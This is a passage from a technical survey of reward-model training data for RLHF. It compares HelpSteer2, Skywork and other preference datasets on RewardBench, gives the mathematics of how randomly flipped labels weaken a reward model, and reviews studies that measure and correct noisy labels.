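κ = 1 − [ Σ (i − j)² · O(i, j) ] / [ Σ (i − j)² · E(i, j) ]

Here O(i, j) is the share of responses that one annotator graded i and the other graded j, and E(i, j) is the share expected if the two graded independently. Because the formula squares the difference between grades, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

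Annotator agreement on helpfulness started at 0.465. NVIDIA and Scale AI, the company that supplied the annotators, clarified the guidelines for unusual cases, removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and kept only the three closest grades for each response. Agreement rose to 0.706. Finally, the team dropped the roughly 10% of prompts where the remaining helpfulness grades differed by more than 2 points, and agreement reached 0.791. In total, it discarded about half of the annotations.

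Some of this rise follows automatically from the selection. If five annotators grade a response 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0, keeping the three closest grades leaves 4, 4 and 3. The remaining grades agree closely, even though two of the five annotators thought the response was poor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can disagree because of taste as well as carelessness, so the filter probably removed some honest differences of opinion along with the mistakes.

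### Four datasets on the same base model

To test the new dataset, the team trained Llama 3 70B on HelpSteer2 and, separately, on three older datasets. It used regression instead of the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model predicts the five grades for each response, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual grades. The reward is a weighted sum of the five predictions.

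| Training data | Size | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 21,362 graded responses | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | over 160,000 messages | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | over 160,000 comparisons | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | over 37,000 graded responses | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

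Open Assistant is a collection of conversations that a worldwide crowd wrote and rated. The overall scores here and in the rest of this section are plain averages of the four categories and leave out Prior Sets.

This is a single-source comparison, so it does not show whether adding HH-RLHF to HelpSteer2 would help or hurt.

Dataset size does not explain the ranking either. The first HelpSteer is also small, with about 10,000 prompts, yet its model came last, 22.7 points behind HelpSteer2's. HelpSteer's prompts are business tasks with long documents attached, and its responses all came from one 43-billion-parameter model. HelpSteer2's responses are three times as long on average and come from stronger models. Its annotators were also less swayed by wordiness, since the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06. Any of these differences could have contributed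 to the gap, as could the extra annotators.

The ranking of the older datasets also depends on the test. In the Tulu 2.5 experiments, DPO gave almost the same results with HelpSteer as with HH-RLHF, but here HelpSteer is 7.8 points behind.

HelpSteer2's lead over Open Assistant comes almost entirely from Chat Hard and Safety. The two models tie on Chat, where both score lowest of the four. Wang and colleagues expected the Chat Hard result because they designed the dataset to separate good answers from excellent ones. The good Safety and Reasoning scores surprised them, since HelpSteer2 has no data aimed at either.

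The comparison probably favours HelpSteer2 somewhat. The team tried five learning rates, apparently on HelpSteer2, and kept the same settings for the other datasets except for the number of passes through the data (two for the HelpSteer datasets and one for the larger ones). Another learning rate might have suited HH-RLHF better. HH-RLHF also records only which reply a worker chose, and the paper does not explain how the team turned those choices into regression targets. Finally, the team searched for the weights on the five grades that gave the best RewardBench results, so the 88.8 partly reflects tuning on the benchmark. These advantages might be worth a few points, but they are unlikely to account for a 15-point lead over HH-RLHF.

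### Comparing the results with pooled models

In June 2024 the RewardBench leaderboard also listed reward models that other groups had trained on large pools. An RLHFlow model built on Llama 3 8B scored 87.1. The RLHFlow model described earlier scored 84.7, so this is probably a second model from the same project. ArmoRM, also built on Llama 3 8B, scored 90.8. It predicts several qualities of a response and uses a small extra network to weight them for each prompt.

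The HelpSteer2 model falls between the two pooled models at 88.8, but it has almost nine times as many parameters. NVIDIA's own 340-billion-parameter model scored 92.0 when trained on HelpSteer2, and that 3.2-point gain is larger than the gap between the 70B model and either pooled model. If larger base models generally make better reward models, an 8B model that comes close to a 70B one is evidence in favour of its training pool. But the Tulu team's 13B model beat its 70B model when both were trained on the six-source mix, so larger base models do not always make better reward models.

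ArmoRM's score is also hard to credit to its data because the model has an extra network. A fair test would train an 8B model on HelpSteer2 or a 70B model on the RLHFlow pool. The HelpSteer2 paper includes neither experiment, and Wang and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not hold for smaller models.

The category scores are more informative than the totals. The pooled models scored higher in Reasoning (94.7 and 97.3 against 90.7), which Wang and colleagues attribute to specialised reasoning data such as UltraInteract, but lower in Chat Hard (65.8 and 76.8 against 80.3).

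### How much did the loss matter?

HelpSteer2 came with an unusual loss, so some of its success might be due to the loss rather than the data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by training with both kinds of loss on the same prompts and responses.

They could do so because the HelpSteer2 annotators had also compared the two responses directly. Each annotator chose the better response and rated it slightly better, better or much better. Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid. The team averaged the three closest judgments for each prompt, then dropped prompts with wide disagreement and those where the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

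The strength of each preference, m, is 1, 2 or 3. The team tried the regular Bradley-Terry loss and two versions that take m into account:

- Regular: −log σ(gap)
- Margin: −log σ(gap − m)
- Scaled: −m · log σ(gap)

If annotators judged the chosen response "much better" (m = 3) and the reward model scores it 1.0 above the rejected one, the regular loss is 0.31, the margin loss 2.13 and the scaled loss 0.94. The margin loss keeps widening the gap until it is well above 3. The scaled loss has the same effect as including the pair in the training set three times.

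| Training on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Overall | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all five grades | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 |

The best and worst results from a single loss differ by 1.5 points, while in the comparison of four datasets, the other three scored 9.7 to 22.7 points below HelpSteer2. The choice of loss therefore explains little of HelpSteer2's lead, as long as the labels suit the loss. The team concluded that regression and Bradley-Terry do about equally well when the loss accounts for the strength of each preference.

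The experiment does not show how HH-RLHF would have scored with a Bradley-Terry loss. In the closest test, the team used pairs converted from HelpSteer2's grades, instead of the direct comparisons, for the second stage of the two-stage recipe, and the score was 92.9 instead of 93.7. Converting labels from one format to another seems to lower the score, but by far less than 15 points.

The base model mattered more than the loss. Regression on the five HelpSteer2 grades gave scores of 88.8 with Llama 3 70B and 92.4 with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Most of that 3.6-point gain probably comes from the better base model, though some training details also changed between the two papers.

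### Putting the discarded labels back

The team also tested its filtering directly in the follow-up paper. It took the best recipe in the table, put back the 10% of prompts on which annotators had disagreed widely, and trained again. The RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When the team also used all the annotations for each prompt, up to five, instead of the closest three, the score fell to 92.3.

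| HelpSteer2-Preference labels | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| With the disputed prompts put back | 92.7 | 97.8 | 84.2 | 94.2 | 94.6 |
| And with all annotations used | 92.3 | 98.6 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 |

The first two rows are close to an additive comparison, because the larger training set contains the smaller one and the team repeated its learning-rate search for each. Adding pairs made the reward model worse on the chosen target. However, the added pairs came from the same source, with the same prompts, response models and annotators, so the result is evidence about disputed labels and does not show what happens when a builder adds a different dataset. The last row changes both which pairs the team kept and how it calculated the labels.

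The differences are small for single training runs. For each run, the team tested four saved versions of the model and reported the highest RewardBench score. Removing 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, about 0.4% of the total, lowered the score from 93.7 to 93.3, the same size as the difference between the second and third rows. The one-point loss from disputed prompts is more believable, but a builder would want to see it repeated before relying on it.

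### Skywork's three training sets

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a comparison closer to the choice most builders face. They trained reward models on three sets of preference pairs with the regular Bradley-Terry loss, starting from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B.

The largest set was Liu and colleagues' version of the RLHFlow pool, in which they count about 700,000 pairs from eight sources. The middle set was a new pool of about 378,000 pairs that shares no dataset with the RLHFlow pool. The smallest was an 81,973-pair subset of the new pool.

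| Base model | Training set | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 700K | 86.9 | 98.0 | 67.3 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 378K | 91.8 | 94.6 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80K | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 700K | 88.1 | 97.5 | 71.7 | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 378K | 92.6 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 96.7 |
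| Gemma 2 27B | 80K | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |

Liu and colleagues sum up the results as "quality over quantity". The 80K model beats the 700K model by 5.6 points with Llama and 5.7 with Gemma. Most of that difference came from replacing the 700K pool with the unfiltered 378K pool, which raised the score by 4.9 points with Llama and 4.5 with Gemma. Filtering the 378K pool down to 80K added only 0.7 and 1.2 points.

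Every source differs between the two pools, so comparing them cannot show that the RLHFlow pool was too large. The comparison shows that the new sources suit RewardBench better, even with 378,000 pairs. Only the cut from 378,000 to 80,000 pairs tests the effect of using less data.

Most of the gain came from Chat Hard, where the Llama score rose from 67.3 with the 700K pool to 87.3 with the 80K set. Chat Hard is one of four equally weighted categories, so this 20-point rise contributed 5.0 of the 5.6 points gained overall. Reasoning rose by 3.2 points and Safety by 1.2. Chat, which has easier comparisons, fell from 98.0 to 95.8. That fall came with the change of sources, since the filtering itself raised Chat slightly on both base models. A builder whose users mostly ask simple questions might reasonably prefer the larger pool.

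### How the Skywork team chose its 80,000 pairs

The new pool combined HelpSteer2 with OffsetBias, WildGuardMix and Magpie. OffsetBias has about 8,500 pairs in which the rejected response looks polished but contains a specific error. WildGuardMix has safety prompts with refusals and compliant answers. Magpie supplied about 93% of the pool.

Magpie gave Llama models only the opening of a chat, with no question in it, and the model wrote a likely user question and answered it. The dataset has four parts, each named after the Llama model that produced it: about 50,000 pairs from Llama 3.1 405B, and about 98,000 each from Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B. ArmoRM scored five responses to each question, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected responses.

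Liu and colleagues filtered Magpie in four steps.

1. They gave each pair a quality score, the average of ArmoRM's scores for its chosen and rejected responses. This favours pairs in which both responses are good, whether or not one is much better than the other.
2. They noticed that ArmoRM often scored pairs from the 8B model above pairs from the 70B models. They took this to be a bias in ArmoRM, and subtracted 0.1 from the scores of the 8B pairs and 0.05 from those of the Llama 3 70B pairs so that the stronger models would come out ahead.
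3. They divided the pairs by task into mathematics, coding and everything else.
4. They kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of the rest.

This left 59,539 Magpie pairs. Mathematics makes up half of them, up from a little under 30% before filtering (calculated backwards from the percentages). Almost all of the remaining pairs came from the two Llama 3.1 models, and only 42 came from Llama 3 8B.

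The team kept all of OffsetBias and the 7,221 HelpSteer2 pairs in which one response had a higher helpfulness grade. It kept 6,709 adversarial pairs from WildGuardMix after finding that the full adversarial set hurt general performance.

Part of the 80K set's quality therefore comes from ArmoRM, a reward model trained on much more data. ArmoRM chose the winner in nearly three quarters of the final pairs and also decided which pairs to keep.

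### Did filtering help, or did shorter training?

The comparison between the 378K and 80K sets has a simpler problem, because the two models trained for different numbers of steps. Liu and colleagues say that two passes over the 378K set match the number of training steps used for the other sets. At 128 pairs per step, two passes take about 5,900 steps on the 378K set but about 1,300 on the 80K set. One pass over the 700,000 pairs in the RLHFlow pool would take about 5,500 steps, so the statement is roughly right for that pool but not for the 80K set.

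Longer training can make a reward model worse. Wang and colleagues found that their Bradley-Terry models overfitted after a single pass, with much higher error on held-out pairs and lower RewardBench scores. Their dataset was much smaller than Skywork's, so the same may not hold for the 378K pool. Still, a shorter run on that pool might have closed some of the gap.

The comparison also lacks a random subset of 80,000 pairs from the same pool. Without one, we can't tell whether the model improved because the team chose good pairs or because it trained on fewer pairs. Training on a random subset would have taken no longer than training on the filtered one.

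The gain is modest. Filtering helped most in Chat Hard, where it raised the score by 2.8 points with Llama and 3.9 with Gemma, or roughly 13 and 18 of the 456 items. Reasoning scores fell slightly with both models, even though the filter deliberately favoured mathematics and code. Filtering brought an improvement with both base models, but both trained on the same selection of pairs, so the two results are not independent tests of whether filtering helps.

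### Did the selection suit RewardBench?

The Skywork team may have chosen pairs that help with RewardBench more than with reward modelling in general. ArmoRM, which labelled and ranked the Magpie pairs, was one of the best models on RewardBench, and a model trained on its judgments would tend to inherit its strengths there. The team says that the score adjustments worked well in practice and that it did not look for the best values. If it judged this by RewardBench scores, some of the one-point gain could come from choosing a filter that suited the test. However, the team used its own validation set to filter the safety data.

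The Chat Hard scores are a more specific reason for caution. Wang and colleagues compared their best model, trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, with Skywork's 27B model on each part of Chat Hard. The correct answers were chosen by people for some parts and by GPT-4 for others.

| Part of Chat Hard | Correct answers from | NVIDIA 70B | Skywork 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Manual | people | 76.1 | 78.3 |
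| LLMBar Neighbor | people | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| LLMBar Natural | people | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 |
| MT-Bench Hard | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 |

The two models score within 2.2 points of each other wherever people chose the preferred answers, but Skywork leads by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 chose them. Wang and colleagues suggest that Skywork learned GPT-4's preferences from OffsetBias, which GPT-4 labeled. They have an interest in this explanation because it makes their own model look as good as Skywork, but the pattern in the scores is clear.

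GPT-4 labels alone can't explain the gap between Skywork's training sets, however. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also supplied more than half of the labels in the RLHFlow pool, yet the 27B model trained on that pool scored only 71.7 in Chat Hard. The design of OffsetBias is a likelier cause. Its rejected responses are well-written answers with hidden mistakes, and much of Chat Hard tests whether a reward model rejects such answers. An earlier 8B reward model trained with OffsetBias scored 81.8 in the category. Skywork did not report training on the 378K pool without OffsetBias, which would test this directly. The improvement is valuable to builders who want to catch polished but wrong answers, but it is limited to that skill.

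After the release, Liu and colleagues filtered the 80K set again with several language models, leaving 66,000 pairs. The scores rose to 94.9 with Llama and 96.3 with Gemma, and a little further when the team put some discarded Magpie pairs back. They decided not to release these models yet because they could not tell whether the higher scores reflected better rewards or overfitting to RewardBench.

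### What happened to the policies?

Liu and colleagues compared the Skywork reward models only on RewardBench and did not report policies trained with them, so there is no evidence that a policy would benefit more from the 80K reward model than from the 700K one. It might not, because in the Tulu 2.5 experiments a gain of almost 19 points on RewardBench did not improve the policy.

NVIDIA's first results from training policies were modest. Wang and colleagues ran PPO with the 70B HelpSteer2 reward model. The policy's score on MT Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, rose from 7.96 to 8.13. On Arena Hard, which measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's on difficult prompts, its score rose from 39.6 to 39.9, far less than the margin of error. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.603 to 0.563.

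The follow-up paper compares two reward models by training a policy with each, using PPO and starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. One is the older HelpSteer2 reward model, which scored 88.8 on RewardBench. The other is a slightly improved version of the two-stage model, which scored 94.1.

| Policy | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
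| PPO with the older reward model | 8.71 | 38.2 | 49.3 |
| PPO with the newer reward model | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |

The reward model with the higher RewardBench score produced the better policy, most clearly on Arena Hard, where training with the older reward model made the policy worse. The data is only one possible reason, because the two reward models also differ in base model, labels and loss, and the newer one was used for a second round of PPO. The training algorithm had an even larger effect. When Wang and colleagues kept the newer reward model but replaced PPO with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, the Arena Hard score rose from 58.6 to 85.0.

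## How much of the harm comes from wrong labels?

Wrong labels are an obvious possible cause when a new dataset makes a reward model worse, and the Tulu 2.5 team suspected them in StackExchange. Random mistakes narrow the gap between two responses' scores but usually leave the better response on top. In a simple model of pooling, they lower accuracy only when more than a quarter of the new labels are wrong and the builder gives those labels the same weight as the good ones. Mistakes that lean one way, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer, are more harmful because extra data reinforces them in the reward model.

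### What random flips do to a score

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and chance then reverses each label with probability e, the flip rate. A label favours A if the labeller preferred A and the label survived, or if the labeller preferred B and the label flipped:

P(label favours A) = (1 − e) · p + e · (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) · p

If people prefer A more often than not and the flip rate e is below one half, most labels still favour A. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when σ(gap) equals the share of labels that favour A, so A still scores higher, but by a smaller gap. If people prefer A 90% of the time (p = 0.9) and no labels are flipped, the gap is 2.20. With 30% of labels flipped, the share favouring A falls to 0.66 and the gap, by coincidence, also falls to 0.66.

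| Flip rate | Share favouring A when p = 0.9 | Score gap | Share favouring A when p = 0.6 | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Flips shrink clear preferences the most. With 30% flips, no gap can exceed 0.85, even for a pair on which everyone agrees.

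RewardBench counts only which response scores higher, so a reward model can get the same result as before even if the gaps between its scores shrink. The size of the gaps does matter in PPO. Halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, so the policy learns less from the same training. A builder who notices this can lower the penalty.

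Flipped labels also stop fitting the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In that model, score gaps add up, so if A beats B by 2.20 and B beats C by 2.20, A must beat C by 4.39. With 30% of labels flipped, the gaps that fit each pair's labels are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.82, and no three scores can produce all of them. Training finds a compromise that keeps the order here, but it could rank close responses in the wrong order if some pairs appear much more often than others.

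### When a noisy source lowers accuracy

The formula assumes unlimited labels. When labels are limited, flips also raise the chance that most of the labels on a question favour the wrong response.

Suppose a builder has n correctly labelled pairs, all comparing the same two kinds of answer, and people prefer the better kind only slightly more than half the time. If each label counts as +1 when it favours the better kind and −1 when it doesn't, the labels average a small positive number δ, with a standard deviation of about 1. Their sum then averages nδ, with a standard deviation of about √n. The larger the ratio of these, δ√n, the more often the majority of labels favours the better kind.

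The builder now adds kn pairs from a source with flip rate e. Each new label averages only sδ, where s = 1 − 2e. The total averages nδ(1 + sk), and its standard deviation is √(n(1 + k)). The vote becomes less accurate when

(1 + sk)² < 1 + k, which is the same as k < (1 − 2s) / s²

With 40% flips, s is 0.2 and the limit on k is 15, so adding noisy pairs hurts when there are fewer than 15 for each clean pair. Adding ten times as many noisy pairs as clean ones makes the pool worth (1 + 2)² / 11, or 0.82 times the clean pairs alone, which is equivalent to throwing away 18% of the clean data. Adding twenty times as many makes the pool worth 1.19 times the clean pairs. When the flip rate is 25% or less, the limit is zero or negative, so adding pairs never hurts.

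| Flip rate of the added source | Most harmful size of addition | Value of the pool at that size (clean data alone = 1) | Size at which the harm ends | Noisy pairs worth one clean pair, if weighted well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | none | 1.00 | none | 4 |
| 30% | 0.5 times the clean data | 0.96 | 1.25 times | 6 |
| 35% | 1.3 times | 0.84 | 4.4 times | 11 |
| 40% | 3 times | 0.64 | 15 times | 25 |
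| 45% | 8 times | 0.36 | 80 times | 100 |

In this model, random noise hurts only because equal weighting treats a noisy label as if it were as informative as a clean one. If the builder instead multiplies each noisy label by s, the pool is worth 1 + s²k times the clean data, which is above 1 for any size of addition, so the harm disappears. The builder needs an estimate of e to set the weight, and *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) suggests getting it by having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data.

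If the base set also has flipped labels, s is the added source's value of 1 − 2e divided by the base set's. For example, adding a source with 35% flips to a base set with 20% flips gives s = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which is just high enough for the added data not to hurt.

The model leaves out strong preferences and memorization. When people strongly prefer one kind of answer, clean labels almost all agree, so equal weighting can hurt at flip rates below 25%. However, a reward model is least likely to get these comparisons wrong. A large network can memorize individual labels instead of averaging over similar ones.

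### How noisy are the public datasets?

In the best-known measurement, from HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs and found roughly 63% agreement. They had selected workers for the quality of their conversations and did not check their labelling accuracy, hoping that varied data would make up for lighter checking. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite higher agreement in two other projects, 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions.

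Estimating a flip rate from the agreement rate requires further assumptions. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, the workers were wrong on 37% of pairs. If both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate e, they would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which gives a flip rate of about 25%. The disagreement could also arise without any mistakes, since two careful labellers would agree 62.5% of the time if people's tastes split three to one on every pair. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the 320 pairs were an unusually poor sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

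In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of the 300,000 labels also favour the lower-scoring response, though they come from the Bradley-Terry model and involve no labeller error. The relationship the paper's theory predicts for noiseless labels still held, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise. Labels that favour the worse response can therefore be an ordinary part of preference data.

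*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports even lower agreement on HH-RLHF. Fifty people recruited online judged pairs from the dataset's test set and matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time. On some trials, the website then presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time. This suggests that many of the choices were weakly held, at least among people paid to read unfamiliar chatbot replies.

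SHP infers preferences from Reddit votes, not from labellers asked to compare two comments. A comment can gain votes for being funny or for appearing where more people see it.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab on five datasets to flag labels that a trained classifier rates as unlikely. It flagged 47.8% of SHP and 39.0% of HH-RLHF, but only 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. These figures are not the percentages of pairs with flipped labels. The HH-RLHF count of 321,600 samples is exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so Cleanlab apparently assessed each response separately. A decent reply that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled. The method suits HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF better, because Pan and colleagues had a score for each response in those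 datasets. The ranking matches the datasets' reputations, but if 47.8% of SHP's pairs were flipped, its labels would be nearly random, which is hard to reconcile with the gain on held-out SHP pairs that Cui and colleagues saw after adding SHP to their pool.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) consider HH-RLHF and Open Assistant low in quality because of limited checks on annotators, weak response models and simple prompts. Datasets with GPT-4 labels improve on these, they argue, but cannot be better than GPT-4's own judgment, which scores 86.0% on RewardBench. Their own dataset of 40,476 pairs has three to five annotators per pair and reaches a weighted kappa of 0.890 after filtering, up slightly from 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference. They are comparing competing datasets with their own, and much of their criticism concerns prompts and responses, which relabelling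 the old pairs would not fix.

### Which labels in HH-RLHF look wrong?

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for suspicious pairs in HH-RLHF by training ten Llama 2 7B reward models on the same data in different random orders. For each pair, they averaged the chosen score minus the rejected score across the ten models and called the result the preference strength. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative strength, which means the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label.

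In some labeled pairs, the two replies barely differ. In one pair with a preference strength close to zero (0.0027), a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both replies only ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind.

The team sorted the training pairs by preference strength, divided them into tenths and trained a separate model from scratch on each. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than random guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The remaining tenths produced much better models, although the tenth with the strongest preferences did not produce the best one. That model's training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, which the team took as a sign that it was learning superficial patterns.

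This experiment compared separate subsets, so it does not measure how much accuracy falls when a builder adds the lowest tenth to the rest. The team came closer to measuring that by starting with the weakest pairs and adding progressively stronger ones, retraining from scratch each time. The team found that overcoming the incorrect preferences took a substantial amount of good data. When it started with the strongest pairs instead, and the set contained no incorrect preferences, validation accuracy did not fall as training went on.

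The result partly follows from the method. The ten models learned the majority pattern in HH-RLHF, so the pairs with negative strength contradict that pattern. A model trained only on those pairs will learn the opposite pattern and do badly on validation pairs that mostly follow the majority. The minority labels aren't necessarily mistakes. HH-RLHF mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and a label that is right by one standard may look wrong by the other.

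On the validation set, GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% among those near zero, and 16.4% among the 500 lowest. This suggests that many of the lowest-strength labels are wrong, although GPT-4 and the reward models could share a bias toward longer or more polished answers.

### What happens when researchers flip labels on purpose?

To avoid having to identify bad labels, Shen and colleagues created their own by flipping a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS (votes from Chatbot Arena) and SafeRLHF. They then trained reward models of three sizes. Each figure below is a model's accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, as a share of the best accuracy that model reached on the same dataset.

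| Base model | Parameters | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama | 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that reward models tolerate flipped labels well until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong, both on held-out pairs and on RewardBench. Reporting accuracy as a percentage of the model's best makes the models look a little more robust than they are, because random guessing already gets 50%. For example, a model with a best accuracy of 65% that kept 90% of it would score 58.5%, losing more than two fifths of its advantage over guessing.

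The models behaved much as the formula predicts. As flips increased, the predicted probability that the chosen response would win moved toward 0.5 instead of reversing. This happened fastest for HH-RLHF and LMSYS, which Shen and colleagues read as a sign that HH-RLHF may have more noise to begin with. Flips compound with existing errors, so if 25% of a dataset's labels are already wrong at random, flipping a random 30% of all its labels makes 40% of them wrong.

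Flipping labels can improve a reward model's calibration, which is how closely its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. For models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were flipped. The models had been overconfident, and the noise lowered their confidence without making them better at judging responses.

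Wu ran a similar test on the full HH-RLHF dataset, repeating each run with several random seeds. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between chosen and rejected scores shrank much faster, halving at 16.3% flips for an 86-million-parameter model and at 32.6% for a 2-billion-parameter one. As the labels became less informative, the smaller model relied more on response length, and the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flips.

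Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N sampling on 200 prompts and judged the chosen responses with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing among more responses shrank as more labels were flipped, and vanished at 50%. All the reward models trained on flipped labels still gave their own picks higher scores as N rose, so a builder watching only those scores would have seen steady progress. The judge was also trained on HH-RLHF, so this test cannot show the effect of mistakes already in the dataset.

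Model size has no consistent effect in these tests. Llama 2 7B lost the most accuracy on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, which fits the idea that larger networks memorize bad labels more easily. But Llama 2 Chat, which is the same size, kept far more of its accuracy. Wu's larger model was also more robust than the smaller one, though the two have different architectures. The clearest evidence of memorization comes from Wang and colleagues at Fudan, whose baseline model's validation accuracy peaked after around 4,500 steps and then declined.

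### How large a loss can random noise explain?

Shen and colleagues also measured how extra data affects accuracy. Each doubling of SafeRLHF raised accuracy the most, by 2.4% to 4.7% depending on the model. Doubling HH-RLHF helped less, and models trained on it reached 95% of their final accuracy with only 10% to 25% of the data. On RewardBench, more data from the same source often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score, and training on 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs gave a higher score than training on 140,000 HH-RLHF pairs.

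These figures put a rough limit on the damage from random flips. In the majority-vote model, adding the most harmful amount of data from a source with 40% flipped labels leaves a pool worth 64% of the clean data, a loss of about two thirds of a doubling. Even at SafeRLHF's highest rate of accuracy gain per doubling, that would lower accuracy by around 3%.

The five sources added in the Tulu 2.5 mix had 3.3 times as many pairs as UltraFeedback. At that size, weighting all pairs equally would hurt only if the added sources' average flip rate were above roughly 34%, measured against a clean base. Even then, the likely loss is smaller than the 70B model's drops of more than 8 points in both Reasoning and Chat Hard. Memorized labels could make the loss larger, but random mistakes alone are still a poor explanation for drops of that size, especially since the same mix helped the 13B model.

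Shen and colleagues also measured what they call a dataset's information content. They represented each response as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then checked how similar the two responses in each pair were. HH-RLHF has far more pairs with very similar responses than UltraFeedback. Compared with training on a random sample of the same size, training only on pairs with dissimilar responses often made the 350-million-parameter model more accurate but made little difference to the larger models. So similar responses probably aren't why HH-RLHF does poorly with models of several billion parameters.

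### Does correcting the labels help?

If wrong labels cause the harm, correcting them should improve the reward model. When the Fudan team flipped the labels in its lowest-strength subsets and retrained on them, validation accuracy improved. The team also trained models on the whole dataset, either flipping the suspicious labels or softening them to mark them as uncertain. These models gave steadier results than the baseline on the original validation set, on a version GPT-4 had relabelled, and on the pairs where the two sets of labels agreed.

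The improvement carried over to the policy. PPO ran more smoothly with the corrected reward models, even without the usual penalty. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies clearly better at handling harmful requests and somewhat better at helpful ones. Each comparison used only 100 prompts, and GPT-4 was used in both the relabelling and the judging.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes a similar experiment with DPO. The team flipped the labels that a model disagreed with, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of summary comparisons. On both datasets, policies trained on the original labels beat the starting model, and policies trained on the flipped version improved more. So the original labels were useful despite their errors, and correcting some of them made them more useful.

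Other methods leave the labels alone and change the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO, which assumes a known flip rate e:

corrected loss = [ (1 − e) · loss(as labelled) − e · loss(reversed) ] / (1 − 2e)

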